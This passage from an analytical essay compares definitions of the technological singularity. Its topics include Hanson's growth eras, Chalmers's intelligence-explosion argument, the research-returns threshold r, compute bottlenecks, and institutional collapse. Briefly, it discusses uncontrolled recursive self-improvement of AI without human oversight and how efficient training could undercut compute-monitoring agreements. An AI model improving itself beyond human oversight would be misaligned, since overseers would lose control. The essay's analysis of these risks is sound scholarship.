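Hanson thought growth had usually been steady, with a few sudden changes of speed. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he defined a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by very rapid and uneven change. At least two singularities had already happened by that definition.

| Economy | Doubling time | Compared with the economy before |
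|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times as fast |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times as fast |

He used population as a stand-in for foragers' output. Population rose from about 10,000 to 4 million in two million years, which is between eight and nine doublings. Each change in growth rate took less time than one doubling of the old economy. The change to farming took a few thousand years, and the change to industry took a few centuries.

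Hanson wrote that if a third jump were of similar size, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. But dividing the fifteen-year doubling time in his table by 60 and by 250 gives a range of about three weeks to three months. His forecast seems to rest on an older estimate. Sandberg reports that an earlier statistical fit by Hanson gave the industrial economy a doubling time of 6.3 years, which would make the next doubling time between nine days and five weeks. Even if the economy doubled only every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year.

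Hanson suggested the cause would be cheap machines that can do most of the mental work people do. A large improvement in one industry makes little difference to the whole economy because each industry is a small part of it. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a substitute for human labor would affect nearly everything. Factories could produce these machines much faster than parents can raise and educate children, and the machines would become cheaper as fast as computers do. Hanson thought the most likely version was a computer copy of a human brain, which would not have to be more intelligent than the original.

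The objection that a curve's knee moves when the graph is rescaled doesn't apply to this definition. On a logarithmic scale, growth within each era is a straight line, and the change from farming to industry is a bend that stays at the same date whatever the graph's height. Historians may disagree about the data and whether they put the bend in 1750 or 1850, but its date doesn't depend on whether an observer understood what was happening.

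One drawback is that two jumps give little basis for predicting a third, and the figures for foragers are largely guesswork. Another is that the definition departs from earlier usage. It counts the Industrial Revolution as a singularity, but would exclude a superhuman machine that solved every problem in mathematics without changing the growth rate. Vinge would have classified both the other way.

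### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007 the word had so many uses that several people set out to classify them. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post that contains the argument about predicting Deep Blue's moves, Yudkowsky divides the field into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger version.

| School and advocate | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so we can date new inventions fairly precisely |
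| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds beyond ours will make the future much stranger | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Better minds can make still better minds | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, until physics sets a limit |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is predicting a future that the second school calls unpredictable. The third school also objects, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would outpace Moore's law. The second and third schools conflict too, since "superintelligence will soon reach physical limits" is a prediction about the world after superintelligence arrives.

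The most striking claims from each view therefore cannot all be true. If someone says that the singularity will arrive on schedule in 2045, that it will take only an afternoon and that nothing about it can be known, at least one of those claims is false.

Yudkowsky was sorting theories rather than definitions, and he was impatient with any that had no argument behind them. His example was an old definition of the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He asked why that moment should matter. The question is fair, but a definition only has to specify what would count as the event, so that people can argue about whether and when it will happen. He also took the event horizon to be the word's original meaning, whereas Vinge wrote in a 2012 reply to Modis that the singularity "is exactly the rise, through technology, of superhuman intelligence".

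Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. Most are versions of Yudkowsky's three. The exceptions include a shift to a new form of organization, as when single cells combined into animals, and a crisis that comes when society grows too complex to stay stable. The list also includes the definition Yudkowsky disliked, by which the singularity may be long past in some fields. One model Sandberg cites puts the fastest progress in physics around 1925. The ninth meaning is that progress becomes infinite at a finite date, but Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find this plausible.

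The differences between these meanings affect what counts as evidence. Curves of past growth can support or undermine the claim that change is accelerating, because that claim describes an existing trend. As Sandberg observes, the curves probably can't test an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. If the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion has not started yet, it won't appear in past data.

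### Chalmers's core meaning

Philosophers had mostly ignored the subject until Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to treat it more rigorously. He distinguished three senses of the word. The loose sense is ever faster change with unpredictable consequences, the very strict sense is speed and intelligence going to infinity, and the moderate sense, which he called the core, is Good's intelligence explosion.

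Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". If computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into four years. The designers need only be what Vinge called weakly superhuman. Either explosion could happen without the other, and Chalmers required only an intelligence explosion for a singularity.

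He then restated Good's argument in more careful steps. AI means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ means one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ means one as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

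1. There will be AI before long, unless there are defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless there are defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless there are defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless there are defeaters.

The defeaters allow for the case Good left out, in which nobody lets the machine build its successor. But Chalmers's conclusion does not quite imply a singularity in his own sense. He let "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades. If human-level AI arrived in 2100, AI+ in 2150 and AI++ in 2200, with human engineers doing the design work throughout, the conclusion would be true without a feedback loop or anything like an explosion. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers defined the singularity as a *rapid* increase to superintelligence by successive generations of machines.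 This definition excludes the slow case, but it requires more than the 2010 argument establishes.

In 2016 Walsh predicted a future that would count as a singularity under Vinge's definition but not under Chalmers's. He expected superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years, but doubted that there would ever be a singularity, because people might have to program most of the improvements themselves.

### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

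The computer scientist Amnon Eden and his co-editors looked for what all accounts of the singularity had in common. In the introduction to their 2012 collection, they presented acceleration and discontinuity as necessary and sufficient for counting a manuscript as being about the singularity. This is a sensible rule for editors, but more modest than a definition of the event. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) added superintelligence as a third element, explaining that the earlier version had taken it for granted. He claimed that these three features describe every careful account of a singularity by the middle of the century.

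The formula describes a body of writing well, but as a definition of an event it has the same problem as Transpolitica's four-part definition, because some of its elements can occur without the others.

| Case | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and passes ours | no | yes | yes |
| Copies of human brains make the economy double every month | yes | yes | no |
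| Superintelligence is one more step in a long cosmic trend | yes | no | yes |

The first case is a model in Sandberg's survey in which progress never speeds up, but people hardly notice it until machines cross the narrow range of human ability. The second is Hanson's forecast. The third is the view of the physicist Eric Chaisson. Eden reports that Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think the next step is more important than earlier ones. None of the three is a singularity by the formula, yet a government that had prepared for a singularity would want to use its plans in all three.

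The third case also shows how vague "discontinuity" is. Chaisson may expect the same events as Eden and disagree only about how important they are on a cosmic scale. Eden uses the word for a turning point in history, for measures of intelligence losing their meaning, and for a horizon past which nobody can foresee or understand events. He also says it could last anywhere from a few hours to several decades. The formula therefore doesn't settle the old disagreement over whether the singularity means the end of human affairs or the failure of foresight, because "discontinuity" can mean either.

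A combined definition also makes the event harder to date. If growth starts to accelerate in 2030, superintelligence arrives in 2040 and institutions fail in 2060, the singularity presumably happens in 2060, when the last condition is met, which is too late for the date to be useful as a warning.

Defining a singularity as any event with at least two of the three elements would include all three cases in the table, but it would also include the Industrial Revolution, which accelerated growth and was a turning point. The three elements are a good list of what people have meant by the word, but this definition leaves open which one matters most.

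Eden found another ambiguity that the formula does not remove. "Superintelligence" covers both machines that may threaten people and people who have enhanced themselves, and he thought using one word for both had badly confused the debate. A parliament worried about dangerous machines might fund research into controlling them, while one that expected enhanced people might ask who could afford the enhancements.

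### Replacing the word

The software entrepreneur Brad Templeton complained in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004) that the word was wrong for those who knew its mathematical meaning and meaningless to everyone else. He compared the change he had in mind to the development of language, which transformed human life although nobody could name the moment it happened. His readers proposed "phase change", "tipping point", "the Emergence" and "the Spike". "Phase change" has the advantage of describing a change that can happen one part at a time, as when ice melts. One reader answered that "singularity" was already well established, and that people only needed a pronounceable label that nobody had taken.

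A decade or so later, the novelist Ramez Naam and the journalist George Dvorsky debated the question in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* Naam said the word encouraged magical thinking, because people who worried about poverty or the climate could tell themselves that the singularity would solve these problems. Dvorsky agreed to retire it, saying that it describes what we don't know rather than what we do. His substitutes included "machine intelligence explosion". The new term made their remaining disagreement, about how dangerous a superintelligent system would be, much clearer.

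The most successful replacement for "the singularity" among researchers is "transformative AI". In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, an organization that funds research on AI risk, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thus uses Hanson's two jumps to measure the size of the change. His definition doesn't require superhuman intelligence, a feedback loop or an inability to foresee what happens next, and historians already know a good deal about the two revolutions it uses as a threshold.

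Whether a change is "comparable" is still a matter of judgment. Growth might leap while most people's lives stayed much the same, or paid work might disappear while growth stayed at 3% a year, and Karnofsky's definition includes no rule for weighing one against the other. The term "transformative AI" also leaves out Kurzweil's enhanced humans unless AI enhanced them. Researchers who have given up the word "singularity" therefore tend to replace it with "superintelligence" for the machine, "intelligence explosion" for the feedback loop and "transformative AI" for the size of the effect.

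## 2013 onwards: defining the singularity by returns on research

Good's 1965 argument did not settle whether each improvement in a self-improving machine would come sooner than the last. The returns definition puts the singularity at the point where improvements start to come at shorter and shorter intervals.

### Three meanings of "return"

People who discuss this subject use "return" in at least three ways.

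- The return on research is the improvement that a given amount of research effort produces, such as the gain in a program's efficiency from a thousand hours of work on it.
- The growth of output is how much more an economy produces each year.
- The return on capital is what investors earn on their money.

Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and earns its owner $50,000 a year, after all expenses, by building more robots of the same design. The return on capital is 50%. If the owners reinvest everything, the robot economy grows by 50% a year and doubles in less than two years. But nobody has made a better robot, so the return on research is zero and the growth is merely exponential.

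Something similar could happen to a whole economy. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of a world where machines do essentially all the work. They found that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research as well would speed up this change, but automating research alone might not bring it about. Wages could rise or fall, since workers would receive a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total income.

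The return on research can also be high while the return on capital is low. A laboratory might double the efficiency of its software every month and go bankrupt because rivals copied each improvement and customers paid less each time. So neither large profits nor losses at AI companies are evidence about whether a singularity is occurring under the returns definition. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns combined the return on research with the return on capital.

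### What a mind gains by improving itself

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what a machine would get back if it invested its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. It could design faster computers, write better algorithms or buy more hardware, and any of these would give it more intelligence to invest. He distinguished this question from Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles within months, which doesn't require any mind smarter than a human.

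He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and these can split more atoms. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until k reached 1.0006. The reaction then doubled every two minutes until they shut it down 28 minutes later.

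The reaction in Fermi's reactor was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed therefore depends on both k and the length of each generation. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly, like Fermi's reactor, while one that can rewrite its own software in an afternoon could improve much faster with the same return on each round.

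Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes. In a "fizzle", returns shrink so quickly that reinvestment achieves almost nothing. For example, if w units of work yield an improvement of log(w), 1,000 units yield about 6.908. Adding that improvement to the original work raises the yield only to 6.915, and a third round makes no visible difference. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. In an "explosion", one system improves itself far faster than the economy around it.

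He defended the third outcome, partly with evidence from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to find. People have also gained a great deal from farming, science and computers, but unlike an AI, they could not use those gains to make their brains larger or faster. This is a good reason to doubt the fizzle, but weak evidence about how fast an AI could improve, because natural selection and engineers search in very different ways, and Yudkowsky called his summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified".

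He also warned against treating the reactor as an argument by analogy. Unlike a self-improving AI, neutrons do not redesign the reactor, so k stays constant and the growth is exponential however large k is. This difference matters for the definition because a finite-time singularity requires the doubling time to keep shrinking.

### A threshold at r = 1

Later researchers have used a simple model to say when that happens. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, measured, for example, in researcher-years. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles capability twice, to four times its earlier level. If r is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple cumulative effort to double capability.

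In general, each doubling of capability requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it also takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the doubling before. This is how the model represents ideas getting harder to find. But if AI does all the research, and twice the capability means twice the research done per month, the work also gets done twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

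times as long as the last. The factor is less than 1 if r is above 1, and greater than 1 if r is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years | after 41 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years | after 9.2 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | never |
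| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | 25 years | never |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years | never |

With r = 2, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, take almost 40 months. Under the formula, infinitely many more doublings then occur in the next five or six weeks. With r = 0.5, capability rises by the same amount every year.

This is the growth equation from von Foerster's doomsday, with e = 1 − 1/r. His equation had e close to 1, which would require a very large r.

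The threshold makes sense only if "twice the capability" means "twice the research". *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) shows how much the choice of scale can matter. If a chess program's strength I rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, nothing dramatic happens when it reaches 1. But if strength is measured by 1/(1 − I), the same program's score is 2 when I is 0.5 and 10 when I is 0.9, and it goes to infinity as I approaches 1.

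A similar trick can push r above 1. If a laboratory squares its capability score, every doubling becomes two doublings, and an r of 0.6 becomes 1.2. The research is no faster, because a program with four times the new score still does only twice as much work. Software efficiency is a fairly good measure because when a program needs half as much computing power, its owner can run twice as many copies on the same machines. It is harder to say how much more work a more intelligent AI does, just as it is hard to say how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth.

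### Scarce computers and unfinished automation

AI researchers find out whether an idea works by running experiments on expensive computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without computing power can't test their ideas, and computing power without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

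labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If we measure research effort this way and keep the stock of computers fixed, doubling the AI labour raises effort by only 46%. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so doublings get faster only if r is above 1.82, rather than above 1. With r = 2, the singularity arrives after 29 years instead of 41 months.

Even this formula lets enough labour make up for any shortage of computers. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is 1 in Greenblatt's formula. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and AI labour grows a thousandfold while the computers stay the same. If the elasticity is 2, research effort grows about 266-fold. If it is 0.5, research effort less than doubles, however much AI labour is added.

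*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two conditions for an explosion: AI labour must be able to replace computing power fairly easily, and self-improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The paper's baseline estimate suggests that replacement is easy enough for an explosion to be possible. An alternative estimate, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggests that it is not, which would rule out an explosion whatever the value of r.

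Tasks that only people can do are another obstacle. If a research project takes 100 days and AI reduces 90 of them to almost nothing, ten days of human work remain. Research can then be at most ten times faster, however capable the AI becomes. Once the pace of research reaches this limit, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, so progress slows even if r is 2.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what this means for a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017. They treated production as a large set of tasks, some automated and some not. When the tasks cannot easily replace one another, the automated ones become cheap, and people spend most of their money on the rest. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Machines transformed agriculture, for example, and it became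 a small part of rich economies. In one of their cases, automating a constant share of the remaining tasks each year produces only ordinary exponential growth.

They also distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. If machines do all the production while technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. If machines also do all the research, output can reach infinity in a finite time. Such a singularity can occur even while humans still do some tasks, if machines can substitute for those tasks well enough.

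The human share of the work may not stay fixed either. In the 100-day project, the limit rises from tenfold to a hundredfold if AI takes over nine of the remaining ten days. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their model of several research sectors, progress in one sector helps research in the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

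On this account, software could have an r below 1 and still be part of an explosion, because better software would help engineers design better chips, which would make up for software's diminishing returns. A definition based on r therefore has to specify whether r describes one technology or the whole economy.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, an economist best known for his work on climate change, looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. He reasoned that computing could make growth accelerate in two ways. Consumers might spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these became cheaper, or firms might replace labour with computers so easily that capital ended up doing nearly all the work. Either change should appear in the statistics long before growth became explosive, and his main tests looked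 for these early signs.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Consumers shift their spending towards goods with rapidly falling prices | No |
| The stock of capital grows ever faster than output | No |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Yes, slowly |
| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Yes, slowly |

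Nordhaus estimated that, at their recent pace, the two rising shares would take about a century to reach the levels associated with a singularity. Kendiukhov summarizes the tests as showing that the singularity was not near, and adds that Nordhaus did not distinguish finite-time singularities from growth that merely keeps accelerating.

Anyone can repeat these tests with public data, but they measure the growth of output and the income from capital, not the return on research. The share of income going to capital can also rise because landlords charge more or monopolies raise their prices. And if AI began to speed up AI research inside a few companies, productivity statistics might not show it for years. A negative result is therefore better evidence against a singularity in the whole economy than against one in software.

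### Estimating r

To estimate r directly, researchers usually divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power to reach the same level of performance. The method works because, when inputs grow at a steady exponential rate, their cumulative total grows at the same rate. An r above 1 then means that efficiency has grown faster than research inputs.

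According to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all have wide ranges that extend above and below 1. The data are also poor, because nobody outside the companies has good figures for their research effort. In 2025, researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gave a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes 12 months, r = 3.6 leads to a singularity in about 30 months, while at r = 0.4 each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last.

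The Forethought researchers expected r to fall as software approached its limits, so they did not forecast infinite growth. They estimated about a 60% chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

Estimates of algorithmic progress have since become more precise, but calculating r also requires knowing how fast cumulative research effort grew. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year. With that estimate, r would be 1.6 if cumulative research effort grew threefold a year over the same period, but less than 0.9 if it grew eightfold.

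AI companies can measure progress using their own data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the record of "pretraining loss" at Anthropic, the AI company where he is chief science officer, a month after OpenAI published its own. Pretraining loss measures how well a language model compresses text before later training teaches it to write code or assist users, and it falls as models improve. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. This suggests that software can improve a great deal without ever larger training runs. But he also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which supports the worry about bottlenecks.

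Growing computing power can also distort the estimates. Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so they look better after a company has scaled up. But an intelligence explosion driven by software would have to happen with roughly fixed computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company used the new algorithms with only the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

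If research effort tripled in that year, the correction would move r from 1.1 to 0.83, across the threshold. Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and computing power does not grow much in that time. He asks the companies to publish the comparison. The example still shows that when an estimate is near 1, even a modest error can change the answer from an explosion to a slowdown.

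Outsiders have closely examined a company's records only once, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, studied data on models, staff and computing power, much of it unpublished. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

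A doubled pace does not imply an r above 1, because progress would also double in pace if research effort began to grow twice as fast and r stayed at 0.5. Tadepalli raises a related objection to the 80% figure. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to buy them more computing power, and once he counts that power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Outsiders can't easily use METR's evidence to resolve the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

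### Inside and outside

All of these measurements use calendar time. Hutter, a computer scientist, asked what an explosion would look like to minds taking part in it and to people only watching.

He imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If engineers doubled the speed of the programs and their world together, the programs would not notice, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up equally. They could detect the change only by looking out at the real world, where people would seem to slow down. If the speed kept rising hyperbolically, an endless future for the programs would fit into a finite time for everyone else, and the outside world would appear to the programs to come to a halt.

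In the r model, a singularity by the calendar may not be one by the programs' own clocks. Suppose r is 2, the programs do all the research, and every gain goes into their speed. By the calendar, each doubling of speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, and the singularity comes after 41 months. But each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before, and the programs do the same amount of work in each year they experience. By their own clocks, each doubling therefore takes 1.4 times as long as the last, so progress slows down and they never reach a singularity.

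Hutter noted that this reverses the situation at a black hole, where only the traveller who falls in sees the journey end. But he doubted that people outside the simulated world would recognize an intelligence explosion. At first they could record the programs and replay the recordings slowly, but later their equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only crude properties such as heat. The programs' messages might look like random noise, since text compressed as far as possible has no visible pattern. Like Chalmers, Hutter distinguished speed explosions from intelligence explosions. He added that intelligence may have an upper limit, as in noughts and crosses, where a perfect player cannot improve.

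The value of r is the same from both viewpoints. Because r compares capability with effort, both the programs and the people watching them would calculate r = 2. They would disagree about whether progress was accelerating, but a convention of measuring doubling times in calendar time would settle this. Needing only one convention is a considerable advantage over the unpredictability definition, which needs several more.

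### A number about research

In principle, r gives a boundary that different observers can agree on, and it fits a large part of what Good and Yudkowsky meant. It also helps anyone deciding how closely to supervise AI research. Kaplan argues that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and a company that knew its r was well above 1 would know it had little time to arrange that oversight. backslashN (2026) worries in a LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that efficient training weakens proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. How long such an agreement could work depends on how quickly software improves.

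But the acceleration after crossing the threshold may not last long or lead very far. Suppose r is 2 for the first five doublings, then drops to 0.5 because researchers have used up the best ideas. Capability grows 32-fold in less than three years, with each doubling faster than the one before. The next three doublings take 14, 29 and 58 months. By the returns definition, the singularity began at the start and ended before the end of the third year, which is odd for something people usually describe as a point of no return.

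We could require r to stay above 1 for some minimum number of doublings. Requiring it to stay there forever would be too strict, since no real process reaches infinity. But any minimum is a convention, and it should depend on how much improvement would make a difference to people, which can't be derived from the equation.

An r slightly below 1 can have a larger effect on society than one above it. With r = 0.9 and a first doubling of 12 months, each doubling takes 8% longer than the last, so the singularity never begins. Yet capability grows a thousandfold in under fifteen years, which could be enough to automate most jobs. The five fast doublings might only improve the efficiency of programs that were already cheap to run, without automating any jobs.

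Two explosions with the same r could still affect people very differently. Hutter contrasts an inward explosion, where a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, with an outward one, where computers of fixed efficiency take up more and more matter. People could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance, but in an outward one they would have to compete with the machines for resources and would probably lose. A parliament assessing whether its pension system will still work would need to know which kind to expect, who would own the machines and whether people would still earn wages.

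## 2015 onwards: defining the singularity by the end of existing human institutions

Some writers define the singularity by what happens to human institutions. The clearest version opens *The Technological Singularity* (2015) by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Carrigan reproduces the passage in *Accelerating into the singularity*. Shanahan writes that history would reach a singularity if technology advanced exponentially and changed life so much that "human affairs as we understand them today" ended. He writes that the economy, the government, the law and the state "would not survive in their present form".

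Shanahan adds that the most basic human values, such as the sanctity of life and the freedom to choose, would be superseded, and that people would have to ask again what it means to be alive or conscious. But values can change while institutions carry on. The British, for example, came to regard slavery as an abomination and abolished it by Act of Parliament. Shanahan's claim about institutions is also the easiest part of the passage to check, because courts and governments leave records.

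Shanahan begins with physics, where he says mathematics breaks down at a singularity and our capacity for comprehension breaks down with it. In history, he describes a singularity as a breakdown of human affairs, so his definition doesn't require events to be incomprehensible. *What it would mean if ordinary human intelligence were enhanced*, the description from his publisher, Penguin Random House, defines the singularity as the idea that intelligent machines or enhanced minds will someday overtake ordinary humans. This is a cause of the breakdown that Shanahan describes.

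### Predicting the end of institutions and defining the singularity by it

People who write online about the end of institutions usually predict it without making it part of the singularity's definition. The LessWrong post *on owning galaxies* criticizes investors who expect to own galaxies after the singularity. It argues that they are imagining a larger version of the current system, when what is coming "totally wipes out all existing structures", and that an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist at the time.

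One commenter under *on owning galaxies* disagrees, arguing that government and economic life after the singularity could develop from what came before if AI systems keep following their developers' written specifications and shareholders and governments resist changes to them. Money might even keep its value. This assumes that a singularity can leave money and property in place. Under Shanahan's definition, that future might contain no singularity at all, so the two would appear to disagree about whether the singularity will happen when their actual disagreement is about whether property will survive.

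A comment on *Chalmers Reply #2*, a post on Hanson's blog, explains how an institution might fail without anyone abolishing it. Property is a social convention, and the present convention is that whoever inhabits a body owns it. The commenter finds it hard to see how ownership could survive once minds can exist in electronic form. For example, suppose a woman who owns a house has her mind copied onto two computers. She and both copies remember buying the house, and existing property law was not designed to determine which of them owns it.

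The writer Max Borders uses social structures to define a separate event, the "social singularity", which he expects to happen alongside the technological one. In *We Should Have The Right To Exit Bad Systems*, Ketry quotes his description of a change from working mostly in hierarchies to working mostly in networks, which "cannot be undone". This change does not require a superhuman mind. According to Bates (2018), in *Should we look forward to the Social Singularity?*, Borders expects secure networking technology to cause it and to make some existing structures obsolete.

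### The case for an institutional definition

The institutional definition is arguably the original one, because Ulam wrote about human affairs being unable to continue and did not mention superhuman minds or failed forecasts.

Defining the singularity by the end of existing human institutions also connects it to things people already care about. Suppose a nurse hears that the singularity is ten years away. If this means that paid work, law and the state will stop working as they do now, she knows her pension is in danger, since it depends on all three. She couldn't tell whether to keep paying into it if "singularity" meant only that AI software will improve at an accelerating rate.

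People living through the change could also observe it, because they can see whether employers pay wages, courts enforce contracts and elections can remove a government. By contrast, Magnus (2026) defends the unpredictability definition in *What the Singularity Actually Means*, a post that an AI assistant wrote from a human's outline, but concedes that people can identify a prediction horizon only after passing it.

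Allenby (2021), in *Governance In The Time Of The Technological Singularity*, tried to observe the change from inside by drawing up a checklist for recognizing the singularity's early stages. It included the breakdown of institutions that had worked since the Enlightenment. He ticked every item. One item was that even the most competent institutions, from the US military to the Chinese Communist Party, could no longer fully cope with the complexity of the world. Such strain is easy to observe, but it is much harder to tell whether an institution is about to end. Five years later, the US military and the Chinese Communist Party were still among the most powerful organizations on Earth.

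Finally, the definition doesn't depend on a particular technology or growth curve, although Shanahan mentions exponential progress. If a drug that stopped ageing made inheritance, pensions and marriage unworkable, the people affected would have the same problem whether or not progress had been exponential.

### How many institutions, and whose?

After its central government collapsed in 1991, Somalia went for years without a working national state, but clan elders still settled disputes, traders still traded and families still raised children. Nobody thought it was a singularity when Somalia lost this one institution and kept at least three others.

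Anyone defending the definition therefore needs to specify which institutions count and how many must end. They could, for example, list the state, law, markets, paid work and the family, and require at least three to end. Three is arbitrary, but the exact number may matter less than it seems, because institutions support one another. In rich countries, roughly half of tax revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, most of which people pay out of wages. If paid work disappeared, states would have to find other revenue or do much less. Institutions are therefore likely to fail in groups, and a threshold of four might give nearly the same date as three.

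The loss also has to affect most of the world. In 1893 a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy, and five years later the United States annexed the islands. Hawaiians lost their state, and American institutions took its place. Conquerors, often with better technology, have replaced the institutions of many other peoples, so without this requirement hundreds of conquests would count as singularities.

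### The date hidden in "as we know them"

Human affairs "as we know them" have already ended several times. DeLong's *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key* lists successive social orders: classical, medieval, imperial-commercial, applied-science, mass-production, global value chains and now one based on algorithms. Someone who grew up before any of these six transitions might have said afterwards that the world they knew had gone.

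If the singularity is the end of existing human institutions, its date depends on when the definition was written. Suppose people replace 1% of the rules and habits that make up their institutions every year. After 69 years, half of the original ones are gone. If losing half counts as the end, human affairs as Ulam's readers knew them in 1958 will end in 2027, and human affairs as Shanahan's readers knew them in 2015 will end in 2084, even though the rate of change is the same every year.

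We could compare institutions with those of twenty years earlier instead of those of a fixed date. At 1% a year, only 18% of the rules change in any twenty-year period, so the singularity never comes unless the rate rises to about 3.4% a year. The institutional definition then no longer depends on the author's date, but it becomes a version of the pace definition, and its threshold is just as hard to justify.

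A better solution is to find something shared by human institutions of every period. If that ended, human affairs as *anyone* has known them would be over, so the definition would not depend on when its author was writing.

### What counts as losing an institution?

An institution can survive in three respects.

- It survives in name if people still use the word for it and keep up its outward forms.
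- It survives in function if it still does its main job.
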